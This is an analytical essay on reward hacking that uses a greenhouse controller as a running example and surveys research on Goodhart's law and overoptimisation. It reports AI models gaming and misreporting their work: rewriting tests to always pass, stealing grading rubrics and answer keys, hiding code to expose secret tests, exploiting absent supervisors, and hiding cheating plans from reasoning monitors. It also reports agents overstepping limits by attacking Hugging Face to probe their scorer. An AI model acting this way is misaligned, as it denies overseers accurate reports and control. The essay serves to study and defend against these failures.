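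Suppose the controller has ten hours of computing time to divide between saving electricity and looking after the plants. The value of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, and the total value is the sum of the two. The best split is five hours each, for a total of 4.47. If the grower measures only electricity, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the controller spends eight hours on electricity and two on the plants. The total falls to 4.24, a loss of 5%. With λ = 0.9, the plants get a tenth of an hour and the loss is 23%.

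The distortion is inevitable under these assumptions, but it may be small. Wang and Huang argue that it gets worse as agents acquire tools. If every pair of tools interacts, five greenhouse devices create at least 15 dimensions of quality and ten devices create at least 55. A grower who makes two checks per device covers up to two-thirds of the dimensions with five devices, but just over a third with ten. To cover the same share as she adds devices, she would have to increase the number of checks with the square of the number of devices.

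Effort spent on measured dimensions improves some unmeasured ones. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion, and that their result doesn't apply where evaluation covers every dimension, as formal verification might.

They are less convincing when they answer the objection that a single overall score could cover all dimensions. They reply that one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But in their own model the total value is one number, and an agent rewarded for it would divide its effort perfectly. A score's usefulness depends on what affects it. The price of the harvest depends on temperature, water and pests, so it may cover more of what the grower wants than a dozen thermometers would. But the price arrives months late and doesn't reflect anything the buyers can't see.

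### Catastrophe as capability grows

In Wang and Huang's model, the worst the controller can do to the plants is ignore them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider agents that do active harm, and look for conditions under which a fixed objective leads a capable agent to catastrophe. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The reward depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about.
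- The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.
- Knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other outcome, or about which outcomes the agent can reach.

Rewards for physical quantities usually meet the first assumption. The paper defines a catastrophe as an average result below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of letting an agent act when it knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is the value when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. It might rearrange the whole world to suit that goal, so the lower baseline is close to zero.

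The theorem gives the least information about the designers' preferences that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D / p

D grows as the lower baseline falls further below the threshold. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, of a capable agent bringing about any one outcome it aims for. When p is small, the designers need to identify many acceptable outcomes, because most will turn out to be unreachable.

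The amount of information required depends heavily on the inputs. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline, including the paper's allowance for its spread, is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, about the size of a small photo file. If p is one in 10¹⁵, it needs about 290 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases would require much more. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

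The last assumption looks wrong for a greenhouse. A grower who knows that the crop thrives at 21.0 degrees can guess that it will do well at 21.1. Marklund and colleagues partly allow for this by grouping outcomes into cells of equal value. The same bound then holds, with p as the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that p would stay tiny, but this assumes that the outcomes in a cell are all reachable in the same environments. A controller can nearly always produce some healthy crop, even though it can't produce one exact sequence of leaf temperatures. If "healthy crop" is a single cell, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

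That reassurance holds only for a controller confined to the greenhouse. If an agent can act on the whole region, outcomes with a healthy crop are no longer all equally good, because in some of them the town has lost its electricity.

Their hypothetical example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds. Outages fall and the count remains accurate, but the risk of a huge blackout rises. The agent also modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests, which opens a measurement gap. Better protection for the simulator would close that gap but leave the thresholds loose.

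The theorem doesn't cover objectives that people keep revising, such as Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward function. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback or limits on capability as remedies. They also prove, in what they call Goldilocks' Law, that even a proxy with very little information can beat the upper baseline if the agent optimises it only mildly. This requires that some of the policies that look equally good at the start are really better than others. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist, but gives no method for finding them.

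### Goodhart's law depends on the errors

Goodhart's law goes back to a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that optimising a measure spoils it much more in some cases than in others.

They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. When the reading is perfect, M is f(q), G is U, and ξ is the target gap. They represent optimisation by considering only cases where M exceeds some level m, then raising m as high as possible.

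| Form of the law | What happens as the proxy rises |
| --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | The goal approaches its maximum and the proxy still tracks it |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy fades to zero |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

A very high score can come from a very good outcome or from a very large error. Which is more likely depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values of each occur. Extreme values are very rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, and much more common in a heavy-tailed one. If large errors are much easier to find than very good outcomes, the highest scores will mostly come from errors.

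If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, raising m still improves the expected goal. With a variance of 4 for the goal, 1 for the discrepancy and no correlation between them, the expected goal is about 80% of m when m is large. Raising m from 10 to 20 therefore raises the expected goal from about 8 to about 16. The target gap also doubles, from 2 to 4, so a growing gap is not enough to show that further optimisation does harm.

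In the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi combine a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is small. The goal averages 1 without optimisation. With one choice of parameters, it falls roughly as 1/m², to about 0.01 at m = 10. Earlier work that assumed the goal and discrepancy were independent found only the weak form for these tails. In this example, a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so it also matters whether the errors occur in the worst outcomes.

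In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find a similar divide in RLHF, where a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. If the reward's error has a light tail, relaxing the penalty can raise true utility without limit. If it has a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model. A forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that the gain in the light-tailed case also requires the error to be independent of true utility.

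*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A proxy for everything people want leaves many things unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tails in advance or say where optimisation will start to do harm, so the paper concludes that developers need to limit optimisation. It also notes that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, so applying them to general-purpose AI requires a judgement about which case is most likely.

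A grower is in a better position, because she can weigh her tomatoes. She could try a thousand settings and compare electricity use with yield to learn how the two usually relate. But she would learn little about the kind of setting that occurs once in a million, and a powerful optimiser might find one.

### When a quantity is good enough

For a physical target to be safe, the actions available to the agent have to be narrow, as well as the result we want. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the agent can use any policy, a reward for a narrow task is hackable when judged against people's broader values. A controller that can only open and close a heating valve, for example, has few ways to ruin the crop while keeping the air at 21 degrees.

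A bounded target also helps. If both the reward and the value of an hour lie between 0 and 1, the target gap for that hour can't exceed 1, which rules out a heavy tail. But the reward has to peak at a good outcome. The temperature reward peaks at 21 degrees, where the plants can thrive, whereas the electricity reward peaks when the greenhouse uses no electricity. Even when the peak is well placed, the controller has a reason to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, perhaps by burning the grower's emergency fuel.

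The third option is to stop optimising early. In the original table, a controller that stopped searching once it had found the thermal screens would serve the grower well. But she would have to look at the plants to know that it should stop there, because the meter would show a further saving if the controller kept searching.

The debate over whether grounding stops reward hacking or moves it to the measurement therefore leaves out a third possibility, that the hack exploits the choice of which quantity to reward. The controller that froze the crop exploited the grower's decision to reward low electricity use, without tampering with the meter. Even a perfect meter wouldn't have prevented this, and the grower would still need a separate check on the crop to discover her mistake.

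## What has happened when rewards came from sensors, simulators and automatic tests?

People have usually found real cases of reward hacking by checking something other than the score, as the grower had to check her crop. Some cases involve physical instruments and others simulators, but the best-documented recent ones come from automatic tests of computer code.

### An evolved radio and a rigged emissions test

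*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. A program set up each candidate design on a real board of transistors joined by programmable switches, measured the output, and bred variants of the designs that scored best. Some of the high scorers amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of generating their own oscillation, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial.

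The output did oscillate, so the reading was true. This is a target gap because the score didn't account for the source of the oscillation. Such a circuit would stop working in a room without computers. Bird and Layzell discovered this dependence by investigating how the circuits worked, since the scores didn't show it. In a simulation, evolution could not have used the radio waves unless a programmer had included them.

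Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a gamed physical test, although people, not an AI, did the gaming. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting about 482,000 cars with software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests a driver follows a set pattern of speeds while the car runs on rollers in a laboratory, so the steering wheel hardly moves. The software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It ran the full emission controls during tests and weakened them on the road.

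Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars on public roads with portable gas analysers on board. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. If regulators cared about pollution in ordinary driving, the laboratory test was their instrument, and the software created a measurement gap between the test result and emissions on the road. For the Jetta, the laboratory reading was too low by at least 14 times the legal limit.

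The gas analysers in the laboratory worked properly. Volkswagen's engineers didn't need to tamper with them because they knew when the measurement would take place. A greenhouse controller that heats the air only on the mornings when the grower checks would exploit the same weakness. The Volkswagen case shows that the inputs a machine already uses for its normal work can be enough to detect a test, though not that a learning system would discover this without an engineer's help.

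In a third case, the data came from a physical instrument that the models could not interfere with. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a 2018 study of models trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. The researchers found the problem when the models did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. The X-ray machines recorded the chests accurately and the training score counted correct answers accurately, so this was a target gap. The designers wanted models that could detect signs of pneumonia in the lungs, but rewarded them for matching labels at particular hospitals.

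Robots that learn from sensors would be the closest comparison to the greenhouse controller. All of the 2025 and 2026 examples in Rogero's survey are software, and the gripper among its early examples, which only appeared to have grasped an object, was simulated. The survey concentrates on language models and coding agents, so its lack of physical robots isn't evidence that learning robots don't interfere with their sensors.

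### Cars that score well by standing still

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a program that generates traffic for testing self-driving cars. Given 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, it produces the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. An engineer can ask for a higher score on any of four channels: safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Each channel is a sum of penalties. The speed channel penalises movement and turning, so despite its name the score rises when cars slow down.

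The table shows what happened when the main model and two versions trained with an older labelling rule were asked for a higher speed score. The older rule gave a safety label only to road users close to a hazard, while the main model's rule gave one to every road user and reduced its weight smoothly with distance.

| Version | Training steps | Rise in speed score | Average speed, compared with the recording | Share of road users stalled |
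| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early, older rule | 40,000 | 51.3 | 61% | 75.9% |
| Later, older rule | 200,000 | 9.5 | 94% | 65.4% |
| Main model | 200,000 | 8.15 | 94.7% | 65.1% |

By the score alone, the early version responded six times as strongly as the main model. But it did so by stopping traffic, which is useless for testing a self-driving car. Lu and colleagues discovered this by comparing the simulated speeds with the recorded ones, a check that was not part of the score.

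Their other check, the share of road users that had stalled, is much less informative. It counts anyone who moves less than 10 centimetres between steps, or slower than one metre per second at ten steps a second. Nearly two-thirds of road users count as stalled even in the main model, presumably because many of the vehicles in the recordings are parked or waiting. Asking the main model for a higher speed score raised its stalled share by only about two percentage points. Someone who saw only the two versions' stalled shares, 75.9% and 65.1%, might conclude that both had the same fault.

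The early version scored highly because its cars were stationary. Their speed was in fact zero and the simulator reported their positions without error, so more accurate measurement would not have changed the score. The high score reflects a target gap, because the score penalised movement while the engineers wanted cautious but plausible driving.

The table doesn't support the paper's claim that the stalling is one of two failures its new labelling rule addresses. The later version with the older rule kept 94% of the recorded speed, almost as much as the main model. It had trained five times as long as the early version and had some other improvements, and either difference could have stopped the stalling.

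It's also debatable whether this counts as "reward hacking", because nobody trained these models to maximise the speed score. They learned to imitate recorded driving, with each recorded path labelled by its scores, and the engineers then asked for paths with better scores than usual. The case is good evidence that a score can rise for the wrong reason, but weaker evidence about what a system does when training rewards it for the score directly.

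The channel for staying on the road had a less obvious problem, which was that its effect depended on the measure used. Asking for better road-keeping raised the score by 0.61 on the paper's preferred measure, which adjusts for how difficult each scene is. The same request lowered the score by 0.12 on an unadjusted measure of leaving the road, and made no difference on a measure based on the centre of the lane. Lu and colleagues report this as a limitation. All three measures could pass for "staying on the road" in a specification, and an engineer who had chosen only the first would have thought that the control worked.

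### Tomatoes that only look watered

In 2017 Jan Leike and others at DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of very small simulated worlds that each isolate one safety problem. In Tomato Watering, an agent walks around a garden and earns reward for every tomato plant that appears to be watered. The plants dry out again, so the agent has to keep watering them. One square contains a bucket, and while the agent stands there it sees every plant as watered, as if the bucket were over its head. Because the reward depends on what the agent sees, it earns more reward by standing on that square than by watering.

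*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these worlds into text so that language models could play them. Four models were tested in Tomato Watering, with 100 episodes of at most 50 steps. Each model received one score based on the plants that looked watered to the agent and another, hidden from the agent, based on the plants that were actually watered. The measurement gap is the difference between the two scores.

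| Model | Score from what the agent saw | Score from plants really watered | Measurement gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The model with the highest visible score watered the fewest plants. Its score was still far below the roughly 55 possible from fully exploiting the bucket. None of the models did well on the real task either, where the maximum score is about 15.

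Çağatan and Zhao say only that the gaps are "consistent with exploiting the observation channel", and their caution is justified. Their prompts contained the grid, the symbol for the agent and the four possible moves, but didn't mention tomatoes, a goal or a reward, to avoid reminding the models of a well-known test. A model that stepped onto the bucket while exploring, or mistook it for a watering can, would have produced the same kind of gap. The model with no gap may never have found the bucket. In another of the worlds, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score for not avoiding an off switch, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

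Çağatan and Zhao checked whether missing instructions explained the failures in a different world, Boat Race. The agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can score by stepping on and off one tile. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction. The paper concludes that the gap between the models is not mainly due to missing instructions. Yet one sentence of instruction closed more than half of that gap, so the missing goal probably matters in the tomato world too. The researchers didn't repeat the check there.

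The stronger evidence comes from training experiments that used reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both measures. After training, the two largest stepped back and forth on one arrow in Boat Race. Their visible score reached about 22, while their hidden score stayed close to zero, out of a possible 50 or so. The game counted every crossing correctly, so this was a target gap, and here training clearly produced it.

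In Absent Supervisor, another world used for training, the shortest path crosses a forbidden square. The visible score deducts a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always deducts it. The supervisor is part of the measurement chain, so the missing penalty is a measurement gap. The 14-billion-parameter model finished with a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. GPT-5-mini, one of four untrained models, had a visible score of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39. All four took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gap arose without any attempt to tell the two situations apart. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, needed to recognise the test because the real penalty for failing it was so large.

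Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to a lack of exploration. The models were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, and training strengthened that behaviour before they had completed a lap or gone the long way round. A lack of exploration can also prevent reward hacking, as with the greenhouse controller that never tries its lamp and so never learns to warm its sensor. The researchers tried to encourage exploration by changing the prompt, lengthening the model's record of its past moves, crediting individual steps and rewarding randomness. None of these fixed the problem, and too much randomness made the models incoherent.

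The training experiments covered four of the nine worlds. They show that training can teach language models to exploit a badly chosen score and a supervisor's absence. They didn't include Tomato Watering, so we don't know whether training would also teach the models to stand on the bucket in that world.

### Tests that run code

A coding test runs a program and checks whether the result matches what the test's author expected. Passing is used as a measure of whether the program works. As with a thermometer reading, the result doesn't depend on how anyone explains the code. But the test is also a program, often stored on the same computer as the program being tested, and the agent is trained to read and change programs.

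Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model proposed changing a verification function so that it always returned "true", and another proposed returning success whenever the input was empty. Either change could let code that doesn't work pass the test, which is the simplest kind of gap between a measurement and what it is meant to measure.

Asking a model not to reward hack has helped little. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried five versions of a prompt on a task where a model reward hacked in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%, and a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. Rogero reproduces these percentages without the number of attempts, so the smaller differences may be chance. In a later METR report, covering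 February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using various methods to steal the grading rubric.

In other cases the agent looks up the answer without tampering with the test. In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made from real software problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Those fixes presumably worked, so they would satisfy a customer who wanted repaired software, but they would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how well the model could program. The 63% figure also depends on the AI auditor, which can misjudge.

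Blocking one route often leads an agent to look for another. When the Qwen team at Alibaba blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around the block. Rogero also describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched online for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

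The studies in Rogero's survey disagree about whether more capable models hack their tests more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same trend, except for Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in task difficulty. Another benchmark in the survey found that models that behave properly on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions. A model's hacking rate on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it gets stuck.

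These cases also bear on Alex Turner's argument that training with reward need not produce a system that seeks reward. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a version of o3 on particular assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded. They then gave it tasks in which a person's instructions conflicted with the grader. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured satisfying the grader over following the instructions, increasingly so as training progressed. This suggests that training on graded tasks can teach a model to work out what the grader will reward. That is closer to seeking reward than Turner's argument would lead one to expect, although satisfying a grader is different from tampering with it.

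Reward hacking in code can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic found that models that learned to hack during training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that it wouldn't learn to associate hacking with disobedience. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this helps and that the method has gaps.

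Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, so developers can check the reasoning as well as the test result. An automatic monitor can read it and report plans to cheat. But when developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models can learn to hide their plans and keep hacking. Similarly, the traffic researchers' comparison with recorded speeds was informative partly because it was not part of the simulated cars' score, and the researchers would have needed another check if they had added it.

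### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

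METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

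| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A made-up example shows how the same results can support such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the model's time horizon is below 20 hours. If the cheating attempts are left out, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the time horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the time horizon is above 20 hours.

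None of the three choices is clearly right, because an attempt in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have succeeded without cheating. Counting the attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, and counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't demonstrate. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

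METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR also cautioned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may lie in the test.

The most serious incident so far took place the following month. During an evaluation of hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Michael Cohen had argued that an advanced agent would investigate which event its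 reward depends on, and these agents at least investigated their scorer. METR relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to examine over a thousand very long transcripts, so its account of the OpenAI agents' motives is less certain than its account of their actions.

### From code to thermometers

The coding cases are direct evidence about the last part of the greenhouse's measurement chain, where the reading is a number in software. An agent that can rewrite a verification function could also rewrite a temperature log if it had access to the file, even though the readings originally came from a thermometer. A grower who gives a coding agent access to her server should expect that it could alter her readings, as other coding agents have altered their tests.

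She can learn much less about the sensor from the same cases. An attempt to fool a test takes seconds, so an agent can make a great many. Suppose an exploit turns up once in a thousand attempts. A coding agent that makes 10,000 attempts a day will find it about ten times a day. A greenhouse controller that gets one attempt each cold evening will need a thousand cold evenings on average, which is almost three years even if every evening is cold. So success rates from coding benchmarks don't apply to heaters and lamps, even for the same model.

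Simulators are a limited guide to how a controller will behave in a real building. The tomato garden has a bucket because its designers wanted to see whether agents would use it. This is a reasonable way to study what an agent does when it can corrupt its own observations, but it can't show how many real greenhouses contain something that works like the bucket. If a grower trains her controller in a simulator where lamps don't warm the thermometer, the controller can't learn during training to raise the reading with the lamps, and it may look safe until it has run for some time in the real building.

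The evolved radio exploited equipment that nobody had considered part of the experiment. Real rooms contain many such unplanned influences, including sunlight, draughts, vibration and interference between wires. A physical sensor may therefore be harder to fool than a coding test in the ways its designers anticipated, but still be vulnerable to influences that no simulator includes. One experiment from 2002 can't establish how often learning systems find these influences, especially since it evolved circuits and did not train a controller.

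### Which cases get published

Known cases are a poor guide to how common reward hacking is. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, describes the cases from one METR report as examples under particular tasks and software, not as estimates of how often frontier models behave this way. A model could hack its reward 80% of the time on one benchmark and very rarely in ordinary use. Transluce, another evaluation organisation, found many cases of coding agents exaggerating their success or evading review in real conversations with users, but classed just under 2% as severe.

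The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* reports over three thousand examples of reward hacking in real use, ranging from small annoyances to losses of thousands of dollars. The examples show what can happen and how much harm it can do, but the collection doesn't aim to measure how often reward hacking happens. That would require knowing the total number of sessions, because three thousand cases would be 30% of ten thousand sessions but 0.3% of a million.

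Researchers also tend to study the systems that fail. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, built to observe how reward hacking emerges. The team found it harder than expected to get models to reward hack through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily when trained on examples of hacking, so the team decided to concentrate on those. That is a sensible way to study reward hacking, but it means that future results will come mostly from models chosen because they are prone to it.

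Reward hacking may be underreported in physical systems. When a robot's sensor gives a false reading, the obvious explanation is a fault, so an engineer will probably clean or replace the sensor without asking whether the robot's training rewarded the false reading. Reward hacking is much easier to recognise and report in coding agents, because they leave a written record of every command and often of their reasoning.

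Companies also influence what outsiders learn. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but acknowledges OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Reports of reward hacking include only the hacks that someone detected. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Volkswagen's diesels showed almost no problems in official tests from the 2009 model year until researchers tested a few of them on the road.

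## Is a measurement easier to defend than human preferences?

A reward that ignores human approval can still be hacked. Agents have rewritten their own tests and collected points by stepping back and forth on one tile. People may still find it easier to defend a measurement than their own judgement, but this would help only with the measurement gap, because guarding a sensor doesn't fix a badly chosen quantity.

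### An attack surface with no edge

Suppose the grower stops basing the controller's reward on temperature and instead bases it on her rating of the controller's weekly report on the greenhouse. The controller can now raise its reward through anything in the report that affects her opinion, such as its length, its confident tone, the order of the figures or a photograph of the healthiest bench. She could guard against each influence she notices, but next week's report may contain one she hasn't thought of. Preferences are an open-ended attack surface because nobody can list all the ways in which words and pictures might sway a person.

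A grower can check a thermometer in ice water, but she has no similar way to check her rating of a report. When one grower gives a report 8 and another gives it 6, both may be reporting their opinions accurately, and either might give it 7 on another day. Asking more people averages out this variation, but not a mistake they all share.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to compression. A reward model reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. The score still tends to reflect traits that are easy to detect, such as length and deference, and training amplifies them because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. A thermometer doesn't respond to deference, so an agent can't exploit it that way. But the same survey has a category for hacks that target tools, logs, tests and cameras, and those threaten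 measurements at least as much as human opinions.

### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of how a reward model fails under optimisation are from 2022 and used models much weaker than today's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

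They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the language model's original answers. The researchers fitted α and β to the data. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a gold score of 1, the highest possible with these values. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3, and the gold score falls to 0.75, even though the small reward model scores the chosen answer higher than before.

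Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models delayed the decline. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original language model, which is standard in RLHF, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion.

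The "true" reward in all of this was itself a model. The full error of a reward model has two parts:

score − considered judgement = [score − label] + [label − considered judgement]

The experiment measured only the first bracket. The second includes cases where raters choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, and Gao and colleagues say that leaving it out is the main limitation of their work. They also warn that their curves may no longer hold if systems become able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

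The first bracket is not unique to preferences. A network that predicts tensile strength from a description of a material would also be wrong about some materials, and an agent that searched hard enough would find them. But a researcher could then make the material and measure its strength by pulling it apart.

### The hand in front of the camera

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to doing the task. A simulated robot hand trained this way moved between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

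That remedy improved the raters' view without changing their preferences. They had wanted the hand to hold the object all along, and whether it did was a physical fact. A contact sensor in the fingers would have prevented this trick, though the hand might then have learned to trigger it by pressing its fingers against the table.

The same post also gives a good argument for using preferences, which can capture qualities such as elegance that no instrument measures. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 bits of feedback, which took less than an hour of a person's time. They then spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the robot trained on it did a less elegant backflip.

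More recent evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people whether or not they are right. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model to answer patients' questions. Each patient suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. It learned to be sycophantic even though correct answers earned twice the reward.

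Wong and colleagues built this bias into the reward, so their experiment shows what a model learns from an evaluator that favours agreement. It does not measure how strongly real evaluators favour agreement. The earlier finding that RLHF led people to accept more incorrect answers is more direct evidence that training can exploit human judges.

### Defending an instrument

The simplest way for the grower to protect a temperature reading is to install more thermometers. Suppose the controller has a 10% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently of the others. Its chance of fooling all three is then 0.1%. But if all three send their readings to one data store, and the controller has a 5% chance of getting into it, the overall risk is about 5.1%. A fourth sensor would hardly change that figure, while securing the store would cut it about fiftyfold.

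The calculation also depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. Three unshielded thermometers under the same lamp are no better than one. The grower gets more protection from sensors that work differently and hang in different places.

A sealed instrument protects readings after they are taken. It keeps a secret key inside a case that shows damage if anyone opens it, and uses the key to compute a short code from each reading and its time. An agent that changes the stored reading can't produce a matching code without the key, and it can't pass off last night's reading as tonight's because the time would be wrong. But an agent can still heat a sealed thermometer with a lamp, and the thermometer will attach a valid code to the temperature of its own overheated metal.

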